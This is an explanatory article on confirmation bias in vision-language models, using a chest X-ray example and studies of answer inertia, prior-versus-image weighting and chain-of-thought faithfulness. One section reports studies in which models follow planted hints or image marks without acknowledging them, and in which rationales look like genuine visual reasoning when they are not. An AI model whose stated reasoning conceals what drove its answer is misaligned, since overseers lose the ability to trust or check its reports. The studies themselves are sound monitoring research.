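# Confirmation bias in the step-by-step reasoning of vision-language models

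## What confirmation bias means for a model that reasons about images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Many VLMs write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before giving a final answer. Confirmation bias in a VLM is the tendency to settle on an answer early and keep it despite contradictory evidence in the image. The term comes from the psychology of human judgment, and the comparison with people is only partly accurate.

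*Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), a paper on a system in which models argue over a diagnosis, gives the example of a chest X-ray with a diffuse haze over the lungs. The model first diagnoses pneumonia, an infection of the lung, then reports "patchy consolidations" in the lower lobes in its reasoning. Consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia, means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung, which then looks white on an X-ray. This X-ray shows no consolidation, but the left half of the diaphragm, the sheet of muscle under the lungs, sits higher than it should. This suggests that the lung has lost volume, which points to the correct diagnosis of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

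Lu and Su chose this film to demonstrate their system, so we can't infer from it how often such errors happen. It is also simpler than hospital practice, where a patient can have both conditions at once and a raised hemidiaphragm can have other causes. Still, the model guessed wrong and also reported a finding that was not there but fit its guess.

### How the image and the text enter the model

A VLM uses an image encoder, which is a neural network, to cut a picture into small patches and turn them into lists of numbers. These join the words in the model's input. Each unit of this input is called a token, whether it comes from the image or from a piece of a word. In the model that *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) examines, one image takes up 256 tokens.

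The model then writes its output one token at a time. For an image $I$, a question $Q$ and output tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole text is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid I,Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I,Q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each new token depends on everything to the right of the bar: the image, the question and all the text so far. The image stays the same while the text grows. Once the model has written "pneumonia", that word is part of the input for every later token, and nothing in the formula marks it as provisional. "Consolidation" is a likely word to follow "pneumonia" in radiology writing, whatever the film shows.

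The formula also allows the image to override the text at any step, but how often this happens is an empirical question. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tracked attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, while Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking worked through mathematical and logical problems. As the chain of thought went on, the model put more weight on the reasoning tokens and less on the image.

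Low attention to the image is suggestive, but it does not prove that the image's content is gone. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, researchers planted a concept in a model's activity and measured how often the model reported it as a thought, which a real image normally suppresses. They then replaced the image's internal states with those of a plain grey picture, starting at a chosen layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation). When they started at layer 5 or 15, the rate rose to about 33%, close to the 35% they got with a grey picture. When they started at layer 25 or later, it stayed below 3%. By then the text positions had already taken in the image information that mattered for this measure, so removing the original made little difference.

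### Confirmation bias in people

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard review of the human research, describes the bias as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". The term applies to someone who builds a one-sided case while believing they are weighing the evidence, but not to a lawyer who builds one on purpose.

Nickerson also explains part of the bias in terms of probability. Suppose $D$ is an observation and $H$ a hypothesis. How far $D$ should move anyone depends on the likelihood ratio

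$$\frac{p(D\mid H)}{p(D\mid \text{not } H)},$$

that is, on how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, compared with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. People often attend only to the top half. Apply this to the X-ray, with atelectasis as the only alternative. A haze is what one would expect from pneumonia, but atelectasis can produce one too, so the ratio is not far from 1 and the haze settles little. The raised hemidiaphragm is much more probable under atelectasis. A reader who asks only "would pneumonia look like this?" gets a yes from the haze and has no reason to go looking for the diaphragm.

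The order of evidence also affects what people conclude. Nickerson recounts a 1967 experiment in which people drew 60 coloured chips and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence balanced exactly, but people still tended to favour the urn suggested by the first 30.

Medicine has terms for this. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, lists anchoring (fixing on an early impression and failing to adapt it), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before verifying it) and confirmation bias (seeking support for a diagnosis and ignoring what refutes it). In practice, these errors can combine. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes anchoring as the first step, after which the doctor should adjust the initial impression, but premature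 closure can cut the adjustment short or confirmation bias can distort it. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), a review of 100 diagnostic errors, found that premature closure was the most common single cause.

Even a controlled experiment has trouble separating premature closure from confirmation bias. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Only the early detail made students read faster, which looks like premature closure. But Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students might instead have kept reading only to verify their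 first idea. They had also asked students to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct, which probably made the two biases harder to separate.

The human experiment closest to the problem in VLMs is a 1964 study in which Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter projected blurred colour slides and slowly brought them into focus, stopping short of full sharpness. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the study used eight pictures, three degrees of starting blur, and viewing times of 13, 35 or 122 seconds. (Nickerson's summary differs slightly and has people guessing after each of a series of slides.) The blurrier the starting point, the fewer people could name the picture at the end, although the final image was equally sharp for everyone, and people did worse after an early bad view than without one. Bruner and Potter concluded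 that people form a hypothesis from the blur and hold on to it because no obvious contradiction turns up for a while.

Rohrlich and colleagues think this explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. They argue that the early view fixes how people group the parts of the picture, and that people carry mistakes in that grouping into later views. They cite an earlier study in which people looked at a blurred black puppy with a dark shadow under it, took the shadow for part of the body, and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. As long as they grouped the shadow with the animal, their guesses were bound to be wrong. Rohrlich and colleagues also cite a 1991 experiment in which people were told after each guess whether they were right. If people were merely clinging to a guess, learning that it was wrong should have led them to drop it, but the feedback made no significant difference. That experiment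 used pictures broken into fragments, which produce a weaker effect than blur, so it doesn't rule out the original explanation. It does raise the question, which also applies to models, of whether an early guess stops the viewer from using the evidence or from seeing it at all.

### A working definition

A VLM shows confirmation bias on a question about an image when it gives a wrong answer under these conditions:

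1. The model held that answer as an initial hypothesis, meaning that it favoured the answer, openly or not, before it had weighed the image evidence.
2. Contrary visual evidence was in view: the image contained a feature incompatible with the hypothesis.
3. The model can read that feature correctly when asked afresh, with none of the earlier reasoning in its input.

"Held" needs some way of finding out what a model favours before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use direct answering, which means asking for the answer alone with no written reasoning. The probability that the model gives to each option serves as a stand-in for its belief $B$. Their work is on text-only models, but the same method carries over to images. They then split the process in two:

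$$P(A,R\mid Q,B)=P(A\mid Q,R,B)\,P(R\mid Q,B).$$

Here $R$ is the reasoning and $A$ is the answer. The belief appears in both factors because it can bias the reasoning the model writes and also the answer the model draws from that reasoning.

Requiring the evidence to be in view excludes a related error that sometimes goes by a similar name. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions and found that five language models still picked one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time on one exam. They call this failure to hold back when information is insufficient premature closure. It differs from the X-ray case, where the information was sufficient and supported the opposite conclusion.

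Asking about the image again in a new session serves the same purpose as Bruner and Potter's comparison group. People who had not seen the blurrier versions could name the picture, which showed that the final image was clear enough to recognize. Models allow a stricter test because a researcher can remove the earlier text and show the same model the same image, whereas a person can't unsee the blur. In the X-ray case, this would mean asking the first model only about the diaphragm. Instead, a separate image encoder located the raised hemidiaphragm, so it remains unclear whether the first model could have detected it.

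### Errors that look similar

The most obvious alternative to confirmation bias as an explanation for a VLM's errors is that the model fails to perceive what is in the image. Perceptual errors are the more common kind among radiologists. Brady attributes 60–80% of errors to not noticing the abnormality and 20–40% to noticing it but misjudging what it means. A VLM that cannot make out a diaphragm needs a better image encoder, and reducing bias in its reasoning will not help.

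There is decent evidence that poor perception doesn't explain all of VLMs' errors on images. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions whose correct answer is different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every original right but only 1% of the altered ones, even though it scored 94% on matched control pictures for the altered set. GPT-5 also got 1% of the altered illusions right but only 55% of the controls, so misreading the pictures may account for a good share of its failures.

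*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) took a different approach, using images that contradict common sense. The researchers sampled eight chains of thought per image from each of three models. The chance that at least one reached the correct answer was 15–22 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, and they conclude that the models had access to the visual evidence all along. That is probably right in many cases, but a model is also more likely to guess correctly at least once in eight attempts, especially when only two answers are likely. Asking the model directly about the feature that contradicts common sense is a cleaner test.

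A model can also describe the evidence correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested models on images in which several objects fitted the question equally well. When told to look for the evidence, models listed the candidates more often, but in many responses they still chose one. This is not confirmation bias as defined here, because the questions were ambiguous and there was no contrary evidence.

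Deference to a user usually has the opposite effect to confirmation bias, which makes a model keep an answer it should change. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers argued with a model about its answers to 60 items from an Italian state medical examination. When they argued for a particular option, all 110 of the changes the model made on the first turn were to that option. The two can occur together, though, when a user suggests the diagnosis at the start and the model's reasoning then defends it. Rerunning the question without the user's remark will show how much of the error came from the user. The reasoning can also contain clues. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) sorts the steps of a chain of thought into categories, separating those that refer to the user's belief from those that describe the image.

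The failure hardest to distinguish from confirmation bias is a justification that the model writes after its answer is already fixed. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) notes that work on text-only models has found that written rationales can be unfaithful to the computation behind the answer. If such a rationale accompanies a correct answer and nothing in the image contradicts it, no confirmation bias is involved. But when the answer is wrong and the image plainly shows contrary evidence, the two failures can produce identical transcripts. A test that helps is to change the reasoning, keep the image the same and see whether the answer changes. *Seeing Is Not Checking* does this by planting one false claim at the start of the model's thinking. If the answer follows the claim, the reasoning affected it, but if the answer never changes, the model may have settled on it before writing the reasoning.

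### What "bias" does not imply

"Bias" here describes a pattern in how a model uses evidence, and leaves open what, if anything, the model wants. The model doesn't have to be stubborn or too proud to take back "pneumonia" to fit the definition. Nickerson distinguishes a motivated form of the bias, in which people protect beliefs they care about, from an unmotivated form that appears even when they have no stake in the answer. He regards both as well documented.

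Studies of text-only models measure the pattern in similar ways. *DERELAB* (2026) gives a model new information that should weaken an earlier conclusion and checks whether the answer changes from yes to no. GPT-5.1 made that change correctly only 3.5% of the time. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts a task from 1960 in which people guess a hidden rule about number triples and test their guesses by proposing triples. It counts how many of the proposed triples fit the current guess and how many don't. This count must be interpreted carefully, because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower.

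Much of the human research concerns how people choose what evidence to seek, such as which question to ask or which card to turn over. A VLM given a single image makes few such choices, because the whole film, including the diaphragm, is in its input from the start. Its selectivity has to show up in what it describes and how much weight it gives that description.

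## How the first guess shapes the reasoning that follows

To find out whether a model's first guess affects what it writes, researchers have to measure the guess before the model starts writing. Wan and colleagues developed a method for this in text-only language models, and the studies of images use similar methods.

### Measuring a belief

The factorisation from the previous section treats writing the reasoning (the rationale) and drawing an answer from it as separate stages. A belief could bias the rationale, or it could make the model disregard a fair rationale when it answers.

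Direct answering estimates the model's belief in each option from the probability the model gives that option's text immediately after the question $Q$. Averaging the log probability per token keeps long options from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 then gives $P(A_i\mid Q)$, the estimated belief in option $i$.

They measure the strength of the belief by its normalised entropy. With $n$ options, this is

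$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A_i\mid Q)\log P(A_i\mid Q).$$

Entropy is 1 when the model rates all the options equally and 0 when it puts everything on one of them, so low entropy means a strong belief. It takes no account of which option is correct. For that they use "empirical difficulty",

$$D=\max_{A_i\neq A^*}\log P(A_i\mid Q)-\log P(A^*\mid Q),$$

where $A^*$ is the correct answer. $D$ is positive when the model favours a wrong answer and negative when it favours the right one.

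Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and atelectasis 0.1. The entropy is $(0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303)/0.693\approx0.47$, even though the model is fairly confident, because entropy only gets close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. The difficulty is $\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1\approx2.2$ if the patient has atelectasis and $-2.2$ if the patient has pneumonia, while the entropy is the same in both cases. Confirmation bias is a worry when entropy is low and difficulty is high, meaning the model is confident and wrong.

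### What goes with a strong belief

Wan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, and did most of their analysis on Mistral-7B's answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. When Mistral had a strong initial belief about the answer, it wrote shorter rationales, with more of the text explaining the favoured answer and less giving reasons against the alternatives. The rationales were also more likely to support the answer the model would have given without reasoning, and the model was more likely to keep that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

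These correlations come from sorting the questions into many narrow bands by entropy, averaging within each band and comparing the averages. This keeps the many high-confidence questions from outweighing the rest. It also smooths out differences between individual questions, so a strong correlation between the averages doesn't mean that entropy predicts the model's behavior well on any one question.

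They then looked at which of the two stages goes wrong, using votes from four larger models to determine which answer each rationale supported. As difficulty rose, Mistral's accuracy fell steeply, but its final answer matched its rationale about as often as before. So most of the added errors came from rationales that supported the wrong answer. Mistral's answer also matched the rationale more often when at least one step stated a conclusion outright, about 96% of the time compared with 78–82% when none did.

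A model's own rationale seldom contradicts its belief, so it is hard to tell how the belief affects the answer once the rationale is written. Wan and colleagues therefore gave one model a rationale written by another, on questions where the rationale supported a different answer from the one the first model believed. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral followed OLMo2's rationale 83% of the time when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. OLMo2 followed Mistral's rationale 78% of the time when its belief was weak and 50% when it was strong.

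This is the closest the paper comes to an experiment, and it shows that the belief competes with the written reasoning, but I hesitate to call that bias.

An unbiased reasoner would behave much the same way. Someone who correctly puts the odds at 9 to 1 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9 to change their mind, but at 6 to 4 a ratio above 1.5 is enough. The measure also counts how often a model follows the borrowed rationale, not how often it answers correctly, and some of those rationales were wrong.

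Wan and colleagues also use the models' prior beliefs to explain why written reasoning helps on some tasks more than others. Mistral had the strongest beliefs of the three models, and reasoning lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%, while OLMo2's rose from 62.3% to 76.6%. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, all three models improved. Wan and colleagues argue that commonsense questions leave more room for a prior belief to interfere. A simpler explanation for the algebra results is that the models had hardly any prior belief to interfere with their reasoning. Their direct answers were right 22–29% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

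These findings come from three small text-only models answering multiple-choice questions in a single pass of reasoning. The method needs the probability of every option, which rules out open-ended questions and most commercial models. The evidence is mostly correlational. Text questions also rarely contain an observation that flatly contradicts the first guess, as a raised hemidiaphragm does.

### Early answers to questions about images

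In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 VLMs on multiple-choice questions with pictures, covering mathematics, physics and school science. Twelve were instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason, and six were thinking models. *Seeing Is Not Checking* cites the study as evidence that models reinforce their early predictions instead of revising them.

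Each model wrote a chain of thought of up to five steps. The researchers cut the text off after each step, added the word "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option letter. They did the same with no reasoning. This showed what the model would have answered at each point.

When a model ended up wrong, the probability of the correct answer fell during the reasoning, while the probability of the wrong one stayed high or rose. The probabilities in right and wrong cases diverged early. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this "answer inertia". Some divergence is expected because they grouped the questions by whether the final answer was right, and a model that ends on a wrong answer must by then rate it highly, so the timing of the divergence is more informative than the divergence itself.

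They also recorded the step after which a model's preferred answer never changed again, this time with no limit on the number of steps. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, this came after 1.3 steps on average when the final answer was right and 1.9 when it was wrong. The thinking version settled later, after an average of 4.8 steps when right and 2.9 when wrong, with medians further apart at 6 and 1. Most of the thinking model's right answers began as wrong ones, as the counts below show, so they could not have settled at step 0. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that settling too soon causes the model's wrong answers.

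The counts come from MathVerse, a set of 436 mathematics problems, each in several versions. The text-dominant version gives the full problem as text alongside the diagram, while the vision-only version puts everything in the image.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Right before reasoning | Became wrong | Wrong before reasoning | Became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text-dominant | 272 | 30 (11%) | 164 | 96 (59%) |
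| Instruct, vision-only | 153 | 47 (31%) | 283 | 146 (52%) |
| Thinking, text-dominant | 127 | 5 (4%) | 309 | 185 (60%) |
| Thinking, vision-only | 108 | 16 (15%) | 328 | 162 (49%) |

Reasoning corrected about half or more of the initially wrong answers in each of these rows, which fits poorly with the claim that models reinforce their first answers rather than revise them. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues summarise such counts as a "net gain", the share of wrong answers that became right minus the share of right answers that became wrong. It drops from 0.48 in the text-dominant version to 0.21 in the vision-only one for the instruct model, and from 0.56 to 0.35 for the thinking model. So for this pair of models, reasoning corrects answers less reliably when all the information is in the image. The InternVL3.5 thinking models, however, gained slightly more on the versions that depend on the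 image.

However, the thinking model's corrections are less impressive than they look. Before reasoning, it was right on 29% of the text-dominant problems and 25% of the vision-only ones, while guessing among four options gives 25%. A thinking model has learned to answer after a long chain of thought, so forcing it to answer immediately may produce little more than a guess. Changing a guess is weak evidence that the model would give up a wrong answer it was confident in. The counts combine wrong answers that started at a confidence of 0.9 with those that started at 0.3, so we can't compare how often reasoning corrects each.

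In one example, the model's first guess was correct, and the error that persisted arose in the reasoning. Two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the question asks for angle 2, which lies opposite and is therefore also 50°. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured 50° before it had written anything. After one sentence of reasoning it favoured 130°, and it then explained that the two angles are adjacent and add up to 180°. It never went back to check the diagram.

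Sánchez Villegas and colleagues examined other early errors and found that some came from misreading the diagram and others from applying the wrong rule to a diagram the model had read correctly. The definition of confirmation bias in the previous section requires that the model would probably read the decisive feature correctly if asked afresh, and only some of these errors meet this requirement.

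### Revising an explanation as a video unfolds

Researchers can use video to hold back some of the evidence and see what happens when they reveal it. *Black Swan* (2024) does this with 1,655 short clips of mishaps and pranks, each divided into a lead-up, a surprising event and an aftermath. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman.

Human annotators watched the lead-up and wrote down what might happen next. They then saw the aftermath, marked which of their ideas still held, and wrote new explanations to replace the ones that didn't. Finally, they watched the whole clip and judged their explanations again. This produced a set of plausible hypotheses that later footage had confirmed or refuted.

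The models judged each of these hypotheses with a yes or no. With the surprising event hidden, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a human. With the whole clip visible, the best model, GPT-4o, was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a human. The questions differ between the two conditions, so the small drop in the best model score means little. But seeing the event should make the task easier, and the models' scores show no sign that it did.

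These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. More importantly, people wrote the hypotheses, so a model that wrongly accepted one failed to use the evidence, but not because it had made that guess itself. The errors also came partly from poor perception. On 150 multiple-choice questions with the event hidden, human-written descriptions of the footage raised one model's accuracy from 58.6% to 65.0%, and adding human comparisons of the lead-up and the aftermath raised it to 68.6%.

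Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 71.8% to 77.1% when the event was hidden and fell from 75.4% to 71.8% when it was visible. With 150 questions in each condition, the fall amounts to about five questions, which is weak evidence that reasoning helps to fill gaps but interferes when the evidence is plain. In some cases, GPT-4o did reason from how things usually behave, such as a garbage truck picking up garbage, when the truck in the clip had malfunctioned. The next section covers such expectations.

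In *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters—or Double-Down*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models a video, a hypothesis about it and a new piece of written information, and asked whether the information strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. Each answer was correct for half of the 986 items. One version of VideoLLaMA2 answered "strengthens" 95% of the time, while Video-ChatGPT did so only 22% of the time on the same items. Because models can lean toward either answer, a test of confirmation bias has to rule out a general preference for one answer before counting a result like VideoLLaMA2's as evidence of the bias.

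### Can a reader find the first guess in the trace?

If models wrote down their first guess and how much it swayed them, anyone could check for confirmation bias by reading the chain of thought. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tests whether models disclose a related kind of influence. The paper uses "bias" more broadly, for any feature of the input that systematically sways the answer without bearing on it. Such a feature is different from a first guess, but researchers can add it themselves and so know when it made a difference.

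One study used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk next to an option. Others were in the image, such as a hint written across the picture or a thicker box around one of the objects. When a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 was used to classify whether the chain of thought openly relied on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or did not mention it.

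Instruct models and models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples almost never acknowledged a cue that had changed their answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, acknowledged such cues much more often, but less often for cues in the image than for cues in the text. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

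Balasubramanian and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they tested associations that models had learned in training. In one test, models classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds from images with sometimes misleading backgrounds. Depending on the model, 41–94% of the traces acknowledged relying on the background. In another, models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, which was more common among the women in the dataset. Many traces mentioned gender, but practically none acknowledged using it. The researchers suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, but they say they have no theory to explain the difference.

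The hair-colour result is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because gender may have changed few answers. Accuracy was at most ten percentage points lower when gender pointed the wrong way, so many of the traces that left gender out could have been accurate. The misleading backgrounds lowered some models' accuracy by more than 50 points. But the size of the effect can't fully explain how often models acknowledged a cue, because Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only seven points to the backgrounds and still acknowledged them 70% of the time.

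Some traces showed signs of the cue's influence without mentioning it. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a trace "inconsistent" if its reasoning supports one answer and then abruptly switches to another. In one example, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and more distant than a door, and then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. Such switches were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. But they were less common when the cue was in the image, and models mention those cues least.

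A model can acknowledge a cue in its reasoning and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 scenes of coloured polygons that it could answer correctly on its own. When they added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases the trace didn't mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times, even though all but six of the traces mentioned at least one of the cues. In 35 of the 49 cases, the trace mentioned the hint but not the marks, though the model may not have recognised the marks as such.

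The rate varies considerably between models. Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes. Prompting does not dependably fix the problem. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40 of the polygon scenes, asking it to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The model then acknowledged the cue every time it followed one to a wrong answer, but it gave 39 such answers both with and without these instructions.

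What a reader finds in a trace also depends on what the reader is looking for. In a second experiment, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took problems that were contained entirely in an image and added misleading text hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. Another model then read the traces. When told that there might be a hint, it could often tell that a thinking model had followed it, because thinking models tended to mention the hint. When told only to judge whether the answer rested on the image or on text, it did worse with thinking models, whose long, fluent traces looked like genuine visual reasoning, and better with the short traces of instruct models. One instruct model calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and answered 90°, as the hint had suggested.

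A model's first guess is usually harder to find than a planted hint, because the reader doesn't have a known hint to search for. The pneumonia trace from the previous section, for example, contains no abrupt switch, and the "patchy consolidations" it describes fully agree with the diagnosis. A reader can only discover that something is wrong by looking at the X-ray.

Asking a model for its first guess works better than looking for it in the reasoning text. One can ask for the answer before any reasoning, or cut the reasoning off at several points and ask then, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did. An answer that never changes doesn't by itself prove confirmation bias, because a correct first answer shouldn't change, but these are the cases in which to check the image for contrary evidence. With thinking models, answers from later cut-off points are probably more useful than the first answer,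 which can be close to chance.

Another option is to examine the model's internal states. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports that when a question combines several visual judgments, a VLM's answer becomes readable from these states during the reasoning, often well before the model stops writing. The researchers used this to stop the reasoning early, which saved tokens and raised average accuracy on two benchmarks, partly because some traces would otherwise have ended without an answer. The same kind of detector could show when a model settles on a diagnosis. But it requires access to the model's internal states, and for many commercial models outsiders can't even see the full chain of thought. For OpenAI's o4-mini, Balasubramanian and colleagues had to work from a summary of its reasoning.

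## How models weigh the image against what they expect to see

Many wrong first guesses come from the prior, which is what a model expects from its training before it processes the image. Pneumonia is a common cause of haze on a chest X-ray, so a model may favour it regardless of what the rest of the X-ray shows. Researchers mostly study priors using everyday pictures that contain something odd, because people can easily agree on what is normal and what the picture shows. A later section covers the medical counterpart, atypical anatomy.

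### Familiar things with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on images of well-known things with small changes, such as a puma with an extra leg, an Adidas logo with an extra stripe or a chessboard with an extra row. They asked neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. Accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2%.

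The perfect score on normal pictures shows only that the models have learned facts such as how many legs a puma has, since they can answer "four" without counting. Some of the errors probably come from poor counting. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of answers that matched the expected one fell by 41 percentage points but accuracy rose by only 21, so about half of the change went to other wrong answers. The evidence is better for legs, where a simple classifier using the output of image encoders got the number right 95% of the time, so those encoders had captured the extra leg. Outsiders can't run this test on the commercial models that did badly.

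Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as poorly. Three models from 2026 do much better on a related task. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) showed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon images that defy common sense and asked them to complete a statement with one word. Among replies that fitted either the image or the usual expectation, 90%, 92% and 95% respectively fitted the image. Naming an odd object is probably easier than counting a puma's legs, so it's unclear how much of the difference is progress.

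### Two cues in one decision

Vankadaru and DuTell's main experiments use eleven open models that together have eight designs for feeding images into the language model. Each test item pairs an image with an unfinished statement whose most likely ending contradicts the image. For example, one statement is about the bird on a pirate's shoulder, which most people would expect to be a parrot, but the picture shows an eagle. An item counts for a model only if the model gives the expected answer without the image, which ensures that the model's prior conflicts with the image.

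The main measure is the margin between the two answers,

$$m=\ell_{\text{image}}-\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

where $\ell$ is the raw score that the model gives to the first token of each answer. A positive margin means that the model favours "eagle", and a margin of 1 makes the first token of "eagle" about 2.7 times as probable as that of "parrot". The same margin measured without the image, with its sign reversed, gives the strength of the prior, $\pi$.

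The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted a formula for the chance that "the image wins", meaning that the model gives the answer the image supports:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{image wins})=a\log\tau-b\pi+c.$$

The left side is the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Image clarity, $\tau$, is 1 for an untouched image and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for one blurred by $\sigma$ pixels. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much clarity and the prior matter, and $c$ is a constant.

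For LLaVA-1.5, $a=0.31$ and $b=0.22$. A blur of $\sigma=3$ gives $\tau=1/(1+9)=0.1$, which changes the log-odds by $0.31\times\ln 0.1\approx-0.71$. Since $e^{-0.71}\approx0.49$, the odds that the model follows the image roughly halve. LLaVA-1.5 followed the image 73% of the time when it was clear, so this blur would lower that to about 57%. A stronger prior would have the same effect if $\pi$ rose by $0.71/0.22\approx3.2$, which means that the ratio of the expected answer's probability to the other answer's, measured without the image, would have to be about 25 times as large.

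The blur has to be measured in pixels of the image the model receives. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, which removes most of a blur applied to the full-size photo.

Both weights were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models. The exception was Gemma-3, whose prior weight was not. On most models, blur also lowered the odds by about the same factor whether the prior was weak or strong. A careful person would also rely less on a blurry picture and more on a well-founded expectation, so none of this is a fault in itself. More worryingly, LLaVA-1.5 gave the expected answer on 27% of the items when the image was perfectly clear.

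The two cues are weak predictors of the outcome for any single image. On items held out from the fit, the formula reduced deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from what actually happened, by only 3–10%. Given one image that won and one that lost, the formula gives the winner the higher probability 60–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a model reports the eagle must therefore depend mostly on details of the individual item that neither cue captures. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed system could use the two cues to flag questions on which the model is likely to ignore the image. With predictions this weak, such a system would miss many of those questions and raise many false alarms.

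The three 2026 models also followed the image less often when it was blurred. At the strongest blur, GPT-6.1 Sol followed it 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 91%. Only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear effect of the prior. The researchers had to estimate the strength of the prior from the open models, and a poor estimate could hide a real effect. But Gemini returns some of its own probabilities, and the researchers found no effect when they used those either.

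### Where the image's evidence comes from and where it goes

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts what the model expects. Turning only that object grey lowered LLaVA-1.5's margin by 0.47, while turning everything else grey lowered it by 0.09. On ten of the eleven models, editing the object had a larger effect than editing the rest of the picture, whether the edit was blur, noise or loss of colour. Vankadaru and DuTell also blurred whole images heavily and then restored only the object, typically about a tenth of the pixels. LLaVA-1.5 went with the image 73% of the time after the object was restored, up from 38% when everything was blurred and close to the 78% it reached on the clear versions.

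In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast produced no reliable gain on any of the nine models, and cropping the image to the object lowered the share of answers that followed the image on eight of them. Cropping corrected 13–29% of the answers that had followed the prior, but it also introduced errors in 7–19% of the much larger number of answers that had followed the image. Vo and colleagues got large gains from removing backgrounds, but their models had started with only 17% of the altered images right, so they had few correct answers to lose.

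To find out where evidence of the object reaches the answer, they ran a model on a clear image and replaced some of its internal states with states from a grey copy of the same image. They replaced states in one band of layers at a time, either at the image tokens or at the position where the model produces its answer. If the margin fell as much as it does for the grey image, the evidence must have been at that position in those layers. The evidence was at the image tokens in the early layers and at the answer position in the late layers, with the changeover 53–74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. This fits the earlier finding that replacing an image's internal states in late layers makes little difference.

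The changeover also happened at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior, so models don't seem to handle conflicts through a separate mechanism that could be switched off.

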